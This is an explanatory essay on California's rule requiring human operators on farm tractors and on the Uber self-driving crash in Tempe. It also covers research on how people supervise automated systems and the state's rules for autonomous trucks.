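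The Division of Occupational Safety and Health, known as Cal/OSHA, enforces the code, evaluates proposals to change it and grants temporary exemptions for experiments. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, whose seven members the governor appoints, writes the rules and decides on petitions from the public.

### What the rule requires

Eric Berg, a deputy chief of Cal/OSHA, traces the rule to about 1960 in *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441* (2022), though people usually date it to the 1970s. He explains that the state added the option of an alternative driving position in 1976 and gave the rule's first sentence its present wording in 1977. The board reviewed the rule in 1985, found it necessary and left it unchanged.

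The operator may ride somewhere other than the driver's seat if they can conveniently reach the controls for starting, accelerating, slowing and stopping. They also need steering controls there if the machine travels faster than two miles an hour or needs more steering than the ground or a furrow provides. For seedling planters and similar equipment traveling at two miles an hour or less, a control at the operator's work station that stops the machine immediately is enough, so the rule already accepts the ability to stop such slow machines in place of the ability to steer them.

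Only one exception lets the operator get off the tractor. It covers equipment that follows a furrow in the soil, so a driverless tractor that navigates by satellite doesn't qualify. The operator must have a good view of the machine's path and of any employees nearby, and must stay within ten feet of the controls with nothing to climb over to reach them. The machine may not exceed two miles an hour.

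Federal OSHA, the national workplace safety agency, has no equivalent rule. Steven Fennimore, a weed scientist at the University of California, told the board in June 2022 that growers around Yuma, Arizona, raise the same crops in winter, in fields full of workers, without one. His testimony is in the transcript, the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Public Meeting and Business Meeting* (2022). He also described a 20-acre field in Santa Maria where an autonomous cultivator was working in 2019. The field was empty except for an attendant, who was running behind the machine to obey the rule. (If he really had to run, the machine was going too fast for the exception.)

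According to Agri-Pulse, a farm news service, the rule aimed to prevent rollovers and jumping off moving equipment. Both mainly endanger people riding on the tractor, and operating it without a driver removes the risk to the driver. The rule's defenders today mostly want it to protect workers on foot. Its drafters may have had those workers in mind too, since the furrow exception requires a view of nearby employees. But nobody in 1977 could have asked the question by which a rule with that purpose has to be judged, which is whether a driver protects a picker better than a scanner and a brake do.

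### The first petition

In November 2018 the Association of Equipment Manufacturers, which represents more than 1,000 firms, asked the board to let operators leave automated equipment as long as they followed the manufacturer's instructions. Cal/OSHA requested a copy of those instructions, a list of places where the machines were in commercial use, and any injury data. The association supplied none of these, according to Berg (2019) in *Evaluation of Petition No. 571 to amend title 8 section 3441*. It said that the data didn't exist and that no working machine yet met ISO 18497, the international design standard for highly automated farm machines.

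Cal/OSHA also consulted Stavros Vougioukas, who builds agricultural robots at the University of California, Davis. He was unsure whether the sensors could prevent an injury if a worker fainted or stepped out from behind a tree. He told the agency that avoiding workers on foot "is not a solved problem", and he thought that farms in general still needed a driver on board who could intervene. On another visit, Cal/OSHA staff observed proximity alarms that a mushroom company in Watsonville was testing after a worker on foot died in a 2018 accident with a large vehicle. The company's vehicles all had drivers.

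The board's staff were more open to change. In *Petition File No. 571 Board Staff Evaluation*, safety engineer David Kernazitskas (2019) used the example of GUSS, a driverless orchard sprayer made in Kingsburg, California. It has no onboard controls where an operator could be stationed. A supervisor watches up to ten sprayers through their cameras and can shut any of them down. Kernazitskas recommended an advisory committee to work out suitable protections. He also passed on a warning from the federal National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) that field tests often expose design faults and that the manufacturer shouldn't be the only one testing.

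The board denied the petition in May 2019, a decision that is hard to fault given how little the association had offered. But Cal/OSHA invited the association to try again with data that "conclusively demonstrates" the safety of driverless equipment, which is a strange standard because conventional tractors could not meet it either.

### An experiment in two vineyards

Monarch Tractor, a Californian company founded in 2018, makes a 40-horsepower electric tractor with eight cameras and a neural network trained to recognise people, including people lying on the ground. In August 2021, after nineteen months of negotiation, Cal/OSHA granted the company a temporary experimental variance, which is permission to depart from a rule to test an alternative. The variance covered three tractors at two vineyards in northern California for up to five years, at no more than 3.1 miles an hour.

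The variance had three stages:

- In the first, a trained operator stayed on the tractor for 500 hours or one year, whichever took longer.
- In the second, the tractor could run empty for another 500 hours, while a supervisor on site had a live video feed and could stop it. Monarch had to cover all four seasons across the first two stages.
- In the third, driverless work could continue under a supervisor, with a report to Cal/OSHA every six months.

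Monarch could advance to the next stage only if it had no injuries, accidents, incidents or close calls.

The tractor had to sound a warning when it detected someone 16 to 33 feet ahead, begin braking between 7 and 16 feet, and stop before anyone came within 7 feet. If it failed to brake, the supervisor had to stop it by remote control. At full speed, the tractor travels the 9 feet between the braking and stopping limits in about two seconds. The supervisor had a little under six seconds to react after a first warning at 33 feet, and got no warning about anyone the cameras missed. Apart from responding to warnings, the supervisor had to check the video only twice an hour. The tractor was slow, but the supervisor was a weak backup, so safety depended almost entirely on the cameras.

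In February 2022 Cal/OSHA staff visited a test and found that the workers had been sent out of the field. Berg wrote that this defeated the purpose of the variance, which was to find out whether the tractor could avoid people. But none of the conditions required workers to be there, so the vineyards could follow every instruction and the state could still learn nothing about collisions. The rule on close calls made this worse, because it gave Monarch a reason to keep people away from the tractor and not to record what happened when they came near.

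### The second petition

Monarch had already petitioned the board for a general exception in December 2021, four months into the variance. The exception would apply to machines if the manufacturer certified that they had gone through similar stages, with detection systems, warning signs, emergency stop buttons and the same seven-foot stopping distance.

Cal/OSHA again recommended denial. Monarch had submitted data from 590 hours of autonomous operation, with 40,498 detections of people and no injuries, but Berg considered that too little to show that the tractor was as safe as one with "a sentient operator". The board's staff again recommended an advisory committee. Kernazitskas (2022), in *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation*, thought the rule might be unclear for a tractor whose controls are on a laptop, but found it reasonable to assume that an operator is a person. Tim Bucher,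 the chief executive of Agtonomy, another maker of driverless tractors, argued in Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Electronic Summary Version* (2025) that artificial intelligence "should be considered an operator". On that reading, every autonomous tractor would comply, so the rule would have no effect on them.

At the hearing on 16 June 2022, growers and manufacturers presented driverless tractors mainly as a safety measure. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau called them "the ultimate engineering control", a reference to the hierarchy of controls. Jake Winters, Monarch's head of government relations, mentioned pesticides and rolling tractors. Monarch's chief executive, Praveen Penmetsa, said farmers would keep their drivers and move them "from being on the tractor to watching the tractor". On labour supply, Fennimore said that growers often cannot get a weeding crew when they need one, and that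 a five-day delay can damage a lettuce crop.

Night spraying is the growers' best example. Western Livestock Journal's *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors* quotes a supporter of GUSS who describes the old job as tedious work, mostly at night, "with chemicals spraying all around you".

Mitch Steiger of the California Labor Federation praised Monarch's sensors and wanted them on every tractor. But he said that technology fails and people get tired, so the safest option is "all of these safety devices as well as a person there". Anne Katten of the California Rural Legal Assistance (CRLA) Foundation, which represents farmworkers, worried that a worker could fall in the tractor's path and the machine wouldn't detect them. In that case, she said, "the outcome will be tragic". She added that you can learn little about a Californian vineyard during the grape harvest from a lone tractor in a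 Midwestern wheat field.

Steiger's argument works for people on foot if the driver keeps paying attention while the tractor drives itself. It leaves out the driver, who remains exposed to rollovers, dust and spray. None of the labour speakers mentioned job losses at the hearing. Only supporters of the petition did, and they said there would be none.

Operating Engineers Local 3, a union of heavy-equipment operators, opposed the variance as well as the petition. The board's closed-session agenda that day included an appeal by the union under a variance file number.

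Board member David Harrison, a labour representative, didn't trust Monarch's record. He said the two vineyards were non-union family farms, and he thought immigrant workers without representation were the least likely to report a hazard. The variance partly addressed this objection by letting Cal/OSHA interview workers in private, but interviews reveal only the close calls that someone noticed and is willing to describe. Harrison also pointed out that no worker had spoken in favour of the petition.

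The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board denied the petition by four votes to three. The two labour members and the two specialists in occupational health and safety outvoted both management members and the public member. The board called rulemaking "premature" and told its staff to monitor Monarch's variance.

Winters had already described the problem with this. The variance would end when the state adopted a new rule, when the board decided on a permanent variance for the same two farms, or after five years. If the board would not start on a rule until the variance ended, growers elsewhere had to wait until August 2026.

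### Whom tractors kill

Monarch stated in its petition that tractor accidents cause about a third of farm deaths each year. Citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it also stated that agriculture's death rate is roughly 40 per cent higher than any other industry's, in California and nationally. Kernazitskas lists both figures as the petitioner's assertions. Citing NIOSH, the company called rollovers the leading cause of tractor deaths and injuries.

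Even if these figures are right, they don't show how many lives driverless tractors would save, because they don't separate riders from people on foot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people die in tractor accidents, 70 of them riders and 30 on foot. Removing every driver would prevent the 70 rider deaths, so driverless tractors would reduce total deaths unless they more than tripled deaths on foot. But a new tractor with a roll bar and a fastened seat belt protects its driver fairly well. If those measures cut the 70 deaths to 15, driverless tractors would no longer reduce the total once deaths on foot rose by half.

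Much of the safety benefit Monarch claimed for its tractor comes from equipment that works just as well with a person on board. When someone drives the tractor, it won't run unless the seat belt is fastened, and a sensor shuts it down before it tips over. Katten made a similar point about electric tractors and precision weeders, which farms already use with drivers. Pesticide exposure is different, because only taking the driver off the tractor eliminates it completely.

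A lower total might not satisfy farmworkers anyway. The driver gains the safety and the pickers bear whatever new risk there is.

### Why an empty field is different

In August 2024 Cal/OSHA dropped its opposition to driverless farm vehicles. Debra Lee, whom Governor Gavin Newsom had appointed to lead the agency in June, told the board in a memo that officials had learned much from manufacturers, academics and demonstrations, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board to reconsider driverless tractor ban*. In the memo, she accepted driverless tractors only where no workers are in the zone of danger.

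This seems to contradict section 3441(b), which covers "all" self-propelled equipment and contains no exception for empty fields. Berg wrote in 2022 that any employer running a self-driving tractor without an operator at the controls was breaking the rule unless it had a variance. The likely explanation is that the agency's jurisdiction is limited. Angela Godwin, the agricultural commissioner of Mendocino County, told The Mendocino Voice (2026) that, as she understands it, a field without employees is not a "place of employment", so Cal/OSHA has no authority there. The newspaper noted that Cal/OSHA had not confirmed this.

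Much of the growers' safety case concerns these fields. Kernazitskas observed in 2022 that the operator is typically the only person present during mowing and spraying. If Godwin is right, growers can already run tractors without a driver for the jobs where doing so has the clearest benefit and endangers nobody else. The remaining dispute is about harvesting, laying irrigation lines and other work in which people walk beside the machine.

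What counts as an empty field is less clear. Since April 2026, six Thorvald robots have treated vines with ultraviolet light at night at Bonterra Organic Estates in Mendocino County. Godwin considers such night work consistent with the empty-field reading, but the newspaper reports that a person in the field controls the equipment. Whether a supervisor at the end of a row makes the field a workplace probably depends on how far the zone of danger extends.

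### Evidence under a prohibition

Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers sat on the advisory committee that the board eventually set up. He told The Mendocino Voice that unions had asked for data from Californian farms, but "that data cannot be collected under existing law". The board wants to see a safety record before it changes the rule, but the rule bans the driverless work near people that would produce that record.

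Counting injuries under Monarch's variance could never have settled whether its autonomous tractor was safe around people. By June 2022 Monarch had logged more than 1,300 autonomous hours without an injury. When an event has not occurred in *n* hours, the highest rate consistent with the record, at 95 per cent confidence, is approximately 3/*n* per hour. For 1,300 hours that is about one injury every 430 hours, or nearly five in a full-time working year. Nobody thinks the tractor is that dangerous, but the record cannot rule it out. Showing that the rate is below one injury per 100,000 hours would take 300,000 injury-free hours, all of them near people. Monarch's three tractors, each running 2,000 hours a year, would have needed fifty years to log that many.

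Monarch's count of people detected, 131,758 by the same date, doesn't help much. It can include the same person many times, and it leaves out everyone the cameras missed, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from it.

But the prohibition blocks less evidence than Miiller suggests. An autonomous tractor with an operator at the controls complies with section 3441(b), even if the operator never touches them. Monarch ran its first 500 hours between June 2020 and August 2021, before it had a variance, and Cal/OSHA counted them towards stage one. A company could run its tractors this way among pickers, as developers of driverless trucks do in traffic, and record every time the operator had to brake because the machine hadn't. This would produce data on the detector's misses at a useful rate, without waiting for someone to get hurt. Engineers could also place crouching or half-hidden dummies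 among the leaves in the rows. If the tractor stopped for all of 300 dummies, the same approximation would put its miss rate in those conditions below one per cent.

Neither method would show how people behave around a tractor with no one in the seat, or whether a supervisor some distance away reacts in time. Answering these questions requires a better variance than Monarch's. Vougioukas told the board in 2022 that the variance was too restrictive and the petition's language too vague. He proposed a task force to write benchmarks, let companies expand in steps, and use the results to revise the requirements. Barbara Burgel and Dave Thomas, who both voted to deny, wanted a trial on farms with union representation, which would have addressed Harrison's doubts about reporting.

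The advisory committee found almost no data on injuries involving autonomous tractors in California or abroad. According to Agri-Pulse, accident reports generally don't distinguish autonomous tractors from ordinary ones. At the 2022 hearing, the manufacturers' association cited one system with 8,000 hours of operation and another with more than 10,000. Together, these are far short of 300,000 hours, and the association didn't say how many hours the systems had operated near people.

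### Testing with small machines

Lee suggested in her 2024 memo that the state start with machines unlikely to injure bystanders. They would weigh under 500 pounds, have less than 20 horsepower and travel no faster than two miles an hour. She also called for more data collection. According to Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report*, a trade newsletter, she considered such machines the best way to learn how the technology works around people. The newsletter said her conditions would probably be impossible to meet. Bonterra's robots weigh roughly 900 pounds each, about a tenth as much as a tractor and spray rig, but would still exceed her weight limit.

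Injury records from such small machines would be almost useless for judging the safety of a full-size tractor. A 500-pound machine moving at two miles an hour has about 90 joules of kinetic energy. A 9,000-pound tractor and sprayer moving at Monarch's permitted 3.1 miles an hour has about 3,900 joules, more than forty times as much, and its wheels can crush a person at any speed. Lee chose the small machines because they seldom hurt anyone, so they would probably have a clean record even if their detectors were poor.

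Detection data from small robots could partly apply to tractors. If a small robot failed to recognise a kneeling picker, a tractor with the same cameras and software might fail too. But a tractor's cameras sit higher, its implements can block their view or raise dust, and it needs more room to stop. Like Monarch's count, a robot's own log also omits people the robot failed to detect, so an observer or an independent camera would have to record them. Testing small machines is a sensible way to find faults, but clearing a tractor to work among pickers would still require tests on a tractor.

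### The committee and its options

In November 2024 the board told its staff to convene the advisory committee they had first proposed in 2019. Farm groups, manufacturers, unions, farmworker organisations, regulators and engineers took part. The agenda for the first meeting, the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Autonomous Agricultural Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), listed data collection among the topics to come. The committee met three times. At the last meeting, in Salinas in August 2025, it watched a field demonstration.

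Agri-Pulse reports that the staff then gave the board four options. The state could allow only light, low-powered, slow machines in fields with people. It could require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing, loosely following California's rules for autonomous cars. It could have Cal/OSHA approve each type of equipment before commercial use, with prompt reporting of accidents and near misses. Or it could do nothing new and rely on variances, although only Monarch had gone through that process. Agtonomy had applied for a variance in January 2025.

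Farm groups disliked all three of the active options. Little said the ban had created "an absurd situation", because similar machines already run without a rider in parks and along roadsides. He wanted the rule to allow machines that meet international standards, and doubted that Cal/OSHA could approve each one without long delays. Connie Bowen, an investor who sat in on the committee, warned that young companies that raise money every 18 months would fail if they had to wait a year or more for permits. In an article carried by Rice Farming, Little asked for a comparison with "the real world and what we have right now". That is the right comparison, but meeting a standard doesn't show how a machine compares with current practice. ISO 18497 requires a machine to detect people but, as Kernazitskas noted, sets no benchmark for how reliably it must do so.

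Rob Carrion of Operating Engineers Local 3 wanted more information on incidents and near misses. John Shutske, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and other safety experts proposed combining design standards, black-box recording, geofencing and a final performance review of models that will work near people. Their proposal comes closest of any put to the board to producing the missing evidence, because it would measure near misses and test the actual machine. The board's chair, Joe Alioto, promised more public input and no quick decision.

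Monarch filed notices in November 2025 that it was laying off 97 workers in Livermore. Its variance was due to expire on 6 August 2026 unless Cal/OSHA extended it. The Mendocino Voice checked every board agenda from January to August 2026 and found no item on autonomous equipment. By the end of August the board had published no notice of rulemaking, and the earliest a proposal could appear was at its next meeting, on 17 September.

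## The driver paid to watch a self-driving vehicle

An operator who sits at the controls of an autonomous tractor and never touches them complies with California's farm rule. Companies that test self-driving cars and trucks on public roads employ people, called safety drivers, to do much the same job in traffic. A safety driver watches while the vehicle drives itself and takes over when something goes wrong. This ought to be the strongest kind of supervision, because the person is in the vehicle and can override everything it does, but it failed in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A test vehicle belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road.

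### The crash in Tempe

The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. Just before ten at night, it was travelling at about 44 miles an hour on a dry, lit road with a limit of 45. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was crossing the road where there was no crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had worked for Uber since June 2017 and had completed the same test route 73 times in autonomous mode.

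| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to "bicycle", predicted to stay out of the car's path | Looking down |
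| 1.5 | Classification returns to "other", partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Software predicts a collision and withholds braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | System disengages | Starts to steer left |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software failed to track her path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object although she was walking steadily across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, even though Uber's drivers routinely encountered such pedestrians and the company trained them to expect it.

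When the software finally predicted a collision, it did not brake, because Uber had programmed it to wait one second whenever avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 0.71 g, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert her during it. If hard braking could still prevent the crash after that second, the car would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though braking hard could have made the crash less severe.

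By simple arithmetic, braking at 0.71 g from the moment the software predicted the collision would have cut the impact speed from 39 miles an hour to roughly 17. But Uber had also limited how quickly the braking force could build, and with that limit the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35. The company later raised the limit fourfold and removed the braking delay.

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems on and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Uber solved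 both technical problems within nine months of the crash. Until then it had given up an engineering control and relied on a person's attention, reversing the order of preference in the hierarchy of controls.

A television programme was streaming on Vasquez's phone throughout the trip. An inward-facing camera recorded her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. On the first lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been attending to the tablet that displays the system's messages, but its log contained no such interaction.

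The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. That was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. To stop short of her, the driver had to be braking fully about two seconds before impact, but the software didn't recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before. Vasquez's job was therefore to spot the danger before the software did and without its help.

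She was also alone in the car. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had sent two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to the driver, with a simpler tablet for the notes. This allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB considered the second person a safety measure, both as another observer and as a reminder to the driver of her duties. Supervisors could have used the camera recordings to check on drivers but rarely did. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones, mostly by following up reports. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

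The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing causes it listed were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

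### Why people watch reliable machines badly

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this kind of failure 35 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers regard human operators as unreliable and try to replace them, but leave them the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. One of these tasks is checking that the automatic system is working. Employers therefore ask a person to judge whether the system is doing its job well, even though they installed it because it does that job better than a person.

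The operator's other remaining job is to take over in an emergency. Operators who rarely run the process lose the skill to do it and are less aware of its current state. Yet they have to take over when something unusual has happened, which takes more skill than routine operation. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which almost never need a person, may require the greatest investment in training that person. Employers are unlikely to welcome this advice, since they tend to automate to spend less on people.

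On monitoring, Bainbridge relied on wartime research. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed submarines. He had servicemen watch a pointer on a blank clock face for two hours. The pointer moved one step every second, but twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps. The men had to press a key when they saw a double jump. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later one. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton found a similar decline among people in a simulated self-driving car. Over 40 minutes, they missed more hazards and reacted to them more slowly.

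Complacency is a different problem because it comes from trust and can be there from the first minute. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Their 24 participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while software monitored the engine gauges, and had to step in when the software missed a fault. The software's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. Participants noticed about a third of the software's failures when its reliability was constant and about four-fifths when it varied. The difference disappeared when they had only the gauges to watch. That is a warning against giving a supervisor extra work, as Uber did with the tablet.

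Drivers can watch the road and still fail to intervene. Trent Victor and colleagues, in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), put drivers on a test track in cars that steered and braked reliably for half an hour. Then the car in front moved aside and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation would not avoid. In the groups that drove with supervision reminders or explicit instructions about the system's limits, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. The EU's AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of their tendency to trust a machine too much, but this experiment suggests that telling people about a system's limits gives poor protection.

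The evidence on how lack of practice affects skill is more mixed than Bainbridge's argument suggests. Stephen Casner and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation progressively switched off. The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well, but they did much worse at keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising failed instruments, mental work that automation normally does for them. A safety driver who can still steer well may have the same trouble working out in time what is happening.

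In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues gave people in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning before a hazard, whereas Vasquez got a fifth of a second. People given five seconds acted sooner than those given seven, but their responses were generally worse.

These findings explain the Tempe crash less well than the NTSB implies when it calls the driver's distraction a typical effect of complacency. The programme began streaming a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not fade during the trip the way the attention of Mackworth's servicemen did. Perhaps she had learned from 73 uneventful laps that nobody needed to watch, or perhaps she broke a rule she found tedious. The practical lesson is similar in both cases, since many people who have almost nothing to do at work for months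 will be tempted to do something else.

### Who answered for the crash

Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme. The criminal case went to Sheila Polk, the attorney of neighbouring Yavapai County, because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before. In a letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, and returned the case to the local office. She recommended that the police investigate the driver further.

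Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). The plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed probation, ABC15 reported.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases like this, where people hold someone responsible who had only limited control over what a machine did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the system and the company behind it. Her main examples are the nuclear accident at Three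 Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. She argues that public accounts of both concentrated on the operators' errors and paid less attention to the systems that had confused them.

Vasquez fits the definition only partly. She had a brake pedal, a clear view and enough time, and unlike Air France's pilots, who were at least trying to fly the aircraft, she was knowingly breaking a rule. But she had no control over the decisions that made her inattention fatal. Uber disabled the Volvo's automatic braking, delayed its own, removed her colleague, and rarely checked the recordings that would have shown her breaking the rule. Only Vasquez was prosecuted, although Uber did pay money.

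The Tempe case bears on the argument that the law should require a human operator so that someone is answerable. The driver's presence gave prosecutors an individual to charge, but it is hard to see how it helped Herzberg's family, since Uber could have paid them with or without a driver in the seat. The NTSB, which does not assign blame, addressed its recommendations to Uber and to public authorities, which could change how companies test.

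### Can an employer design better supervision?

Defenders of human oversight can fairly reply that Uber did it badly. When the company resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB wrote that the second person and the camera began to address the problem. Uber was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour, so its later record is weak evidence of whether the changes worked.

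Experimental evidence supports shorter shifts, but only very short ones. Mackworth found that men who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their initial performance. Uber's new two-hour limit is four times as long. No plausible limit on hours would have saved Herzberg, because Vasquez had been on the road for only 39 minutes when the car hit Herzberg, and her longest look away came in the first 20 minutes.

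Attention monitoring would have had a much better chance of preventing the crash. A camera that reacts when a driver looks away for several seconds would have caught the 26.5-second look 23 minutes before the crash, and a supervisor could have called the car in. Monitoring addresses phone use but does much less about misplaced trust in the car. In Victor's experiment, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but more than a quarter still drove into the obstacle.

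The right active task can help keep a supervisor from trusting the automation too much. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). After participants had spent 40 minutes catching few of the software's failures, the experimenters had some of them do the automated task by hand for ten minutes. Those participants caught significantly more failures when the automation resumed. For a safety driver, the equivalent would be driving by hand for part of each hour. Writing notes on a tablet is also active, but it takes the driver's eyes off the road.

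The case for a second person is weaker than it looks. *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by Linda Skitka and colleagues, compared two-person crews with people working alone in a flight simulation and found that the crews made about as many errors from over-reliance on the automation. Both people can trust the automation too much, or each can assume that the other is watching. However, the participants were students, and a colleague in the next seat would presumably have objected if the driver had been watching a television programme.

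Employers can also limit the number of machines per person. Researchers on human-robot interaction such as Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich compare how long a robot can run unattended with how long each intervention takes. If a truck runs alone for 28 minutes and then needs two minutes of help, one person can serve at most fifteen trucks, and fewer in practice because some will need help at the same time. Limiting the number of machines protects against overload, a concern in control rooms such as those supervising driverless mine trucks. But it can't prevent boredom, and staying alert is hardest for someone watching a single machine that almost never fails, as Vasquez was.

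On this evidence, better design can make supervisors look at the road and, with frequent practice, make them more sceptical of the machine. But it can't give them more time to react than the machine leaves them.

### California's bills for a person in the truck

California's legislature twice voted to require a human safety operator on board heavy autonomous trucks. Assembly Bill 316 in 2023 and Assembly Bill 2286 in 2024 would have applied to any autonomous vehicle of 10,001 pounds or more on public roads. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. In his first veto message, he argued that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) already had the authority it needed, and he asked the state's labour agency to look into the effect on drivers' jobs. Neither bill would have immediately affected testing, because the DMV's rules still banned autonomous vehicles of that weight, with or without a person inside.

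The DMV lifted that ban in April 2026. According to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*, a manufacturer must first test with a safety driver on board, then test without one, and only then apply for permission to operate commercially. The state thus requires a person in the cab as a temporary safeguard while the technology is least proven.

Published accounts differ on the mileage requirement for heavy trucks. The Los Angeles Times' *California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters' lawsuit says* (2026) gives it as 500,000 miles at each stage of certification. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* gives 500,000 miles before commercial deployment, 100,000 of them in California. Either distance is long enough to expose a system that often needs a person to intervene, but much too short to measure its rate of fatal crashes,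 because American large trucks are involved in a fatal crash roughly once every 60 million miles.

The rules also cover who is answerable when no one is in the driver's seat. Police in San Bruno stopped an autonomous vehicle after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket, because there was no driver to ticket under state law. Officers can now send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. According to FreightWaves, the manufacturer must inform the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if people were in danger. The rules distinguish remote drivers, who do the driving and are in effect operators, from remote assistants, who are not operators.

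Teamsters California, which represents 250,000 workers, sued the DMV in August 2026 on procedural grounds. State agencies must study the economic effects of any rule that will cost or benefit the state by more than $50 million in a year. The union's lawyer says this one will cost over $280 million in the first year and that the DMV did no such study. William Riggs, who directs a programme on autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, replied that the department had gone through more than a year of proposals, hearings and revisions. Both can be right, since the department could have done all that without studying the economic effects. If the union wins, the rules would presumably go back for more analysis, but the court would not have decided whether the trucks are safe.

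Outside court, the union cites both jobs and safety. *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) reports the union's estimate that about 400,000 people could eventually lose their jobs. The Los Angeles Times reports that California has more than 130,000 freight truck drivers, so the union's estimate must include many people in other work or other places.

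On safety, the union's co-chair Peter Finn pointed to driverless cars that blocked emergency crews, and to robotaxis that stopped in the road during a blackout in San Francisco. These examples support his side better than the familiar one of a driver who brakes at the last second, because a stalled vehicle leaves minutes to act and a person in the cab could drive it away. The DMV instead requires companies to respond to emergency crews within 30 seconds over a communication link, provide access to manual controls, and move their fleets out of an area within two minutes when local officials tell them to. The testing could show whether these measures work as well as a driver on board, if companies and fire departments record how long each blockage lasts.

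Developers' strongest argument against requiring a safety operator is economic. Federal rules let a truck driver drive for 11 hours within a 14-hour window, with a half-hour break after eight hours of driving, and then require ten hours of rest. Aurora Innovation, a developer of self-driving trucks, runs them from Fort Worth to Phoenix, about 1,000 miles, in roughly 15 hours. Jacobs, in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*, calls this about half the time a human driver would need to make the trip legally. Under the rules as she gives them, one driver would need at least 25 and a half hours, so the saving is closer to two-fifths. Two drivers taking turns could also keep a truck moving, but the company would have to pay a second wage. If the limits on driving hours applied to a safety operator, a law requiring one would cancel most of the gain.

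### Aurora's observer

Aurora began hauling freight in Texas without a driver in the spring of 2025, with an observer in the back seat. Within weeks, the observer had moved to the driver's seat. ABC15's *Aurora ready to roll out driverless trucks in Phoenix* reports that PACCAR pushed for the change while the trucks it builds still contained prototype parts. Aurora said that no safety or technical problem prompted the change.

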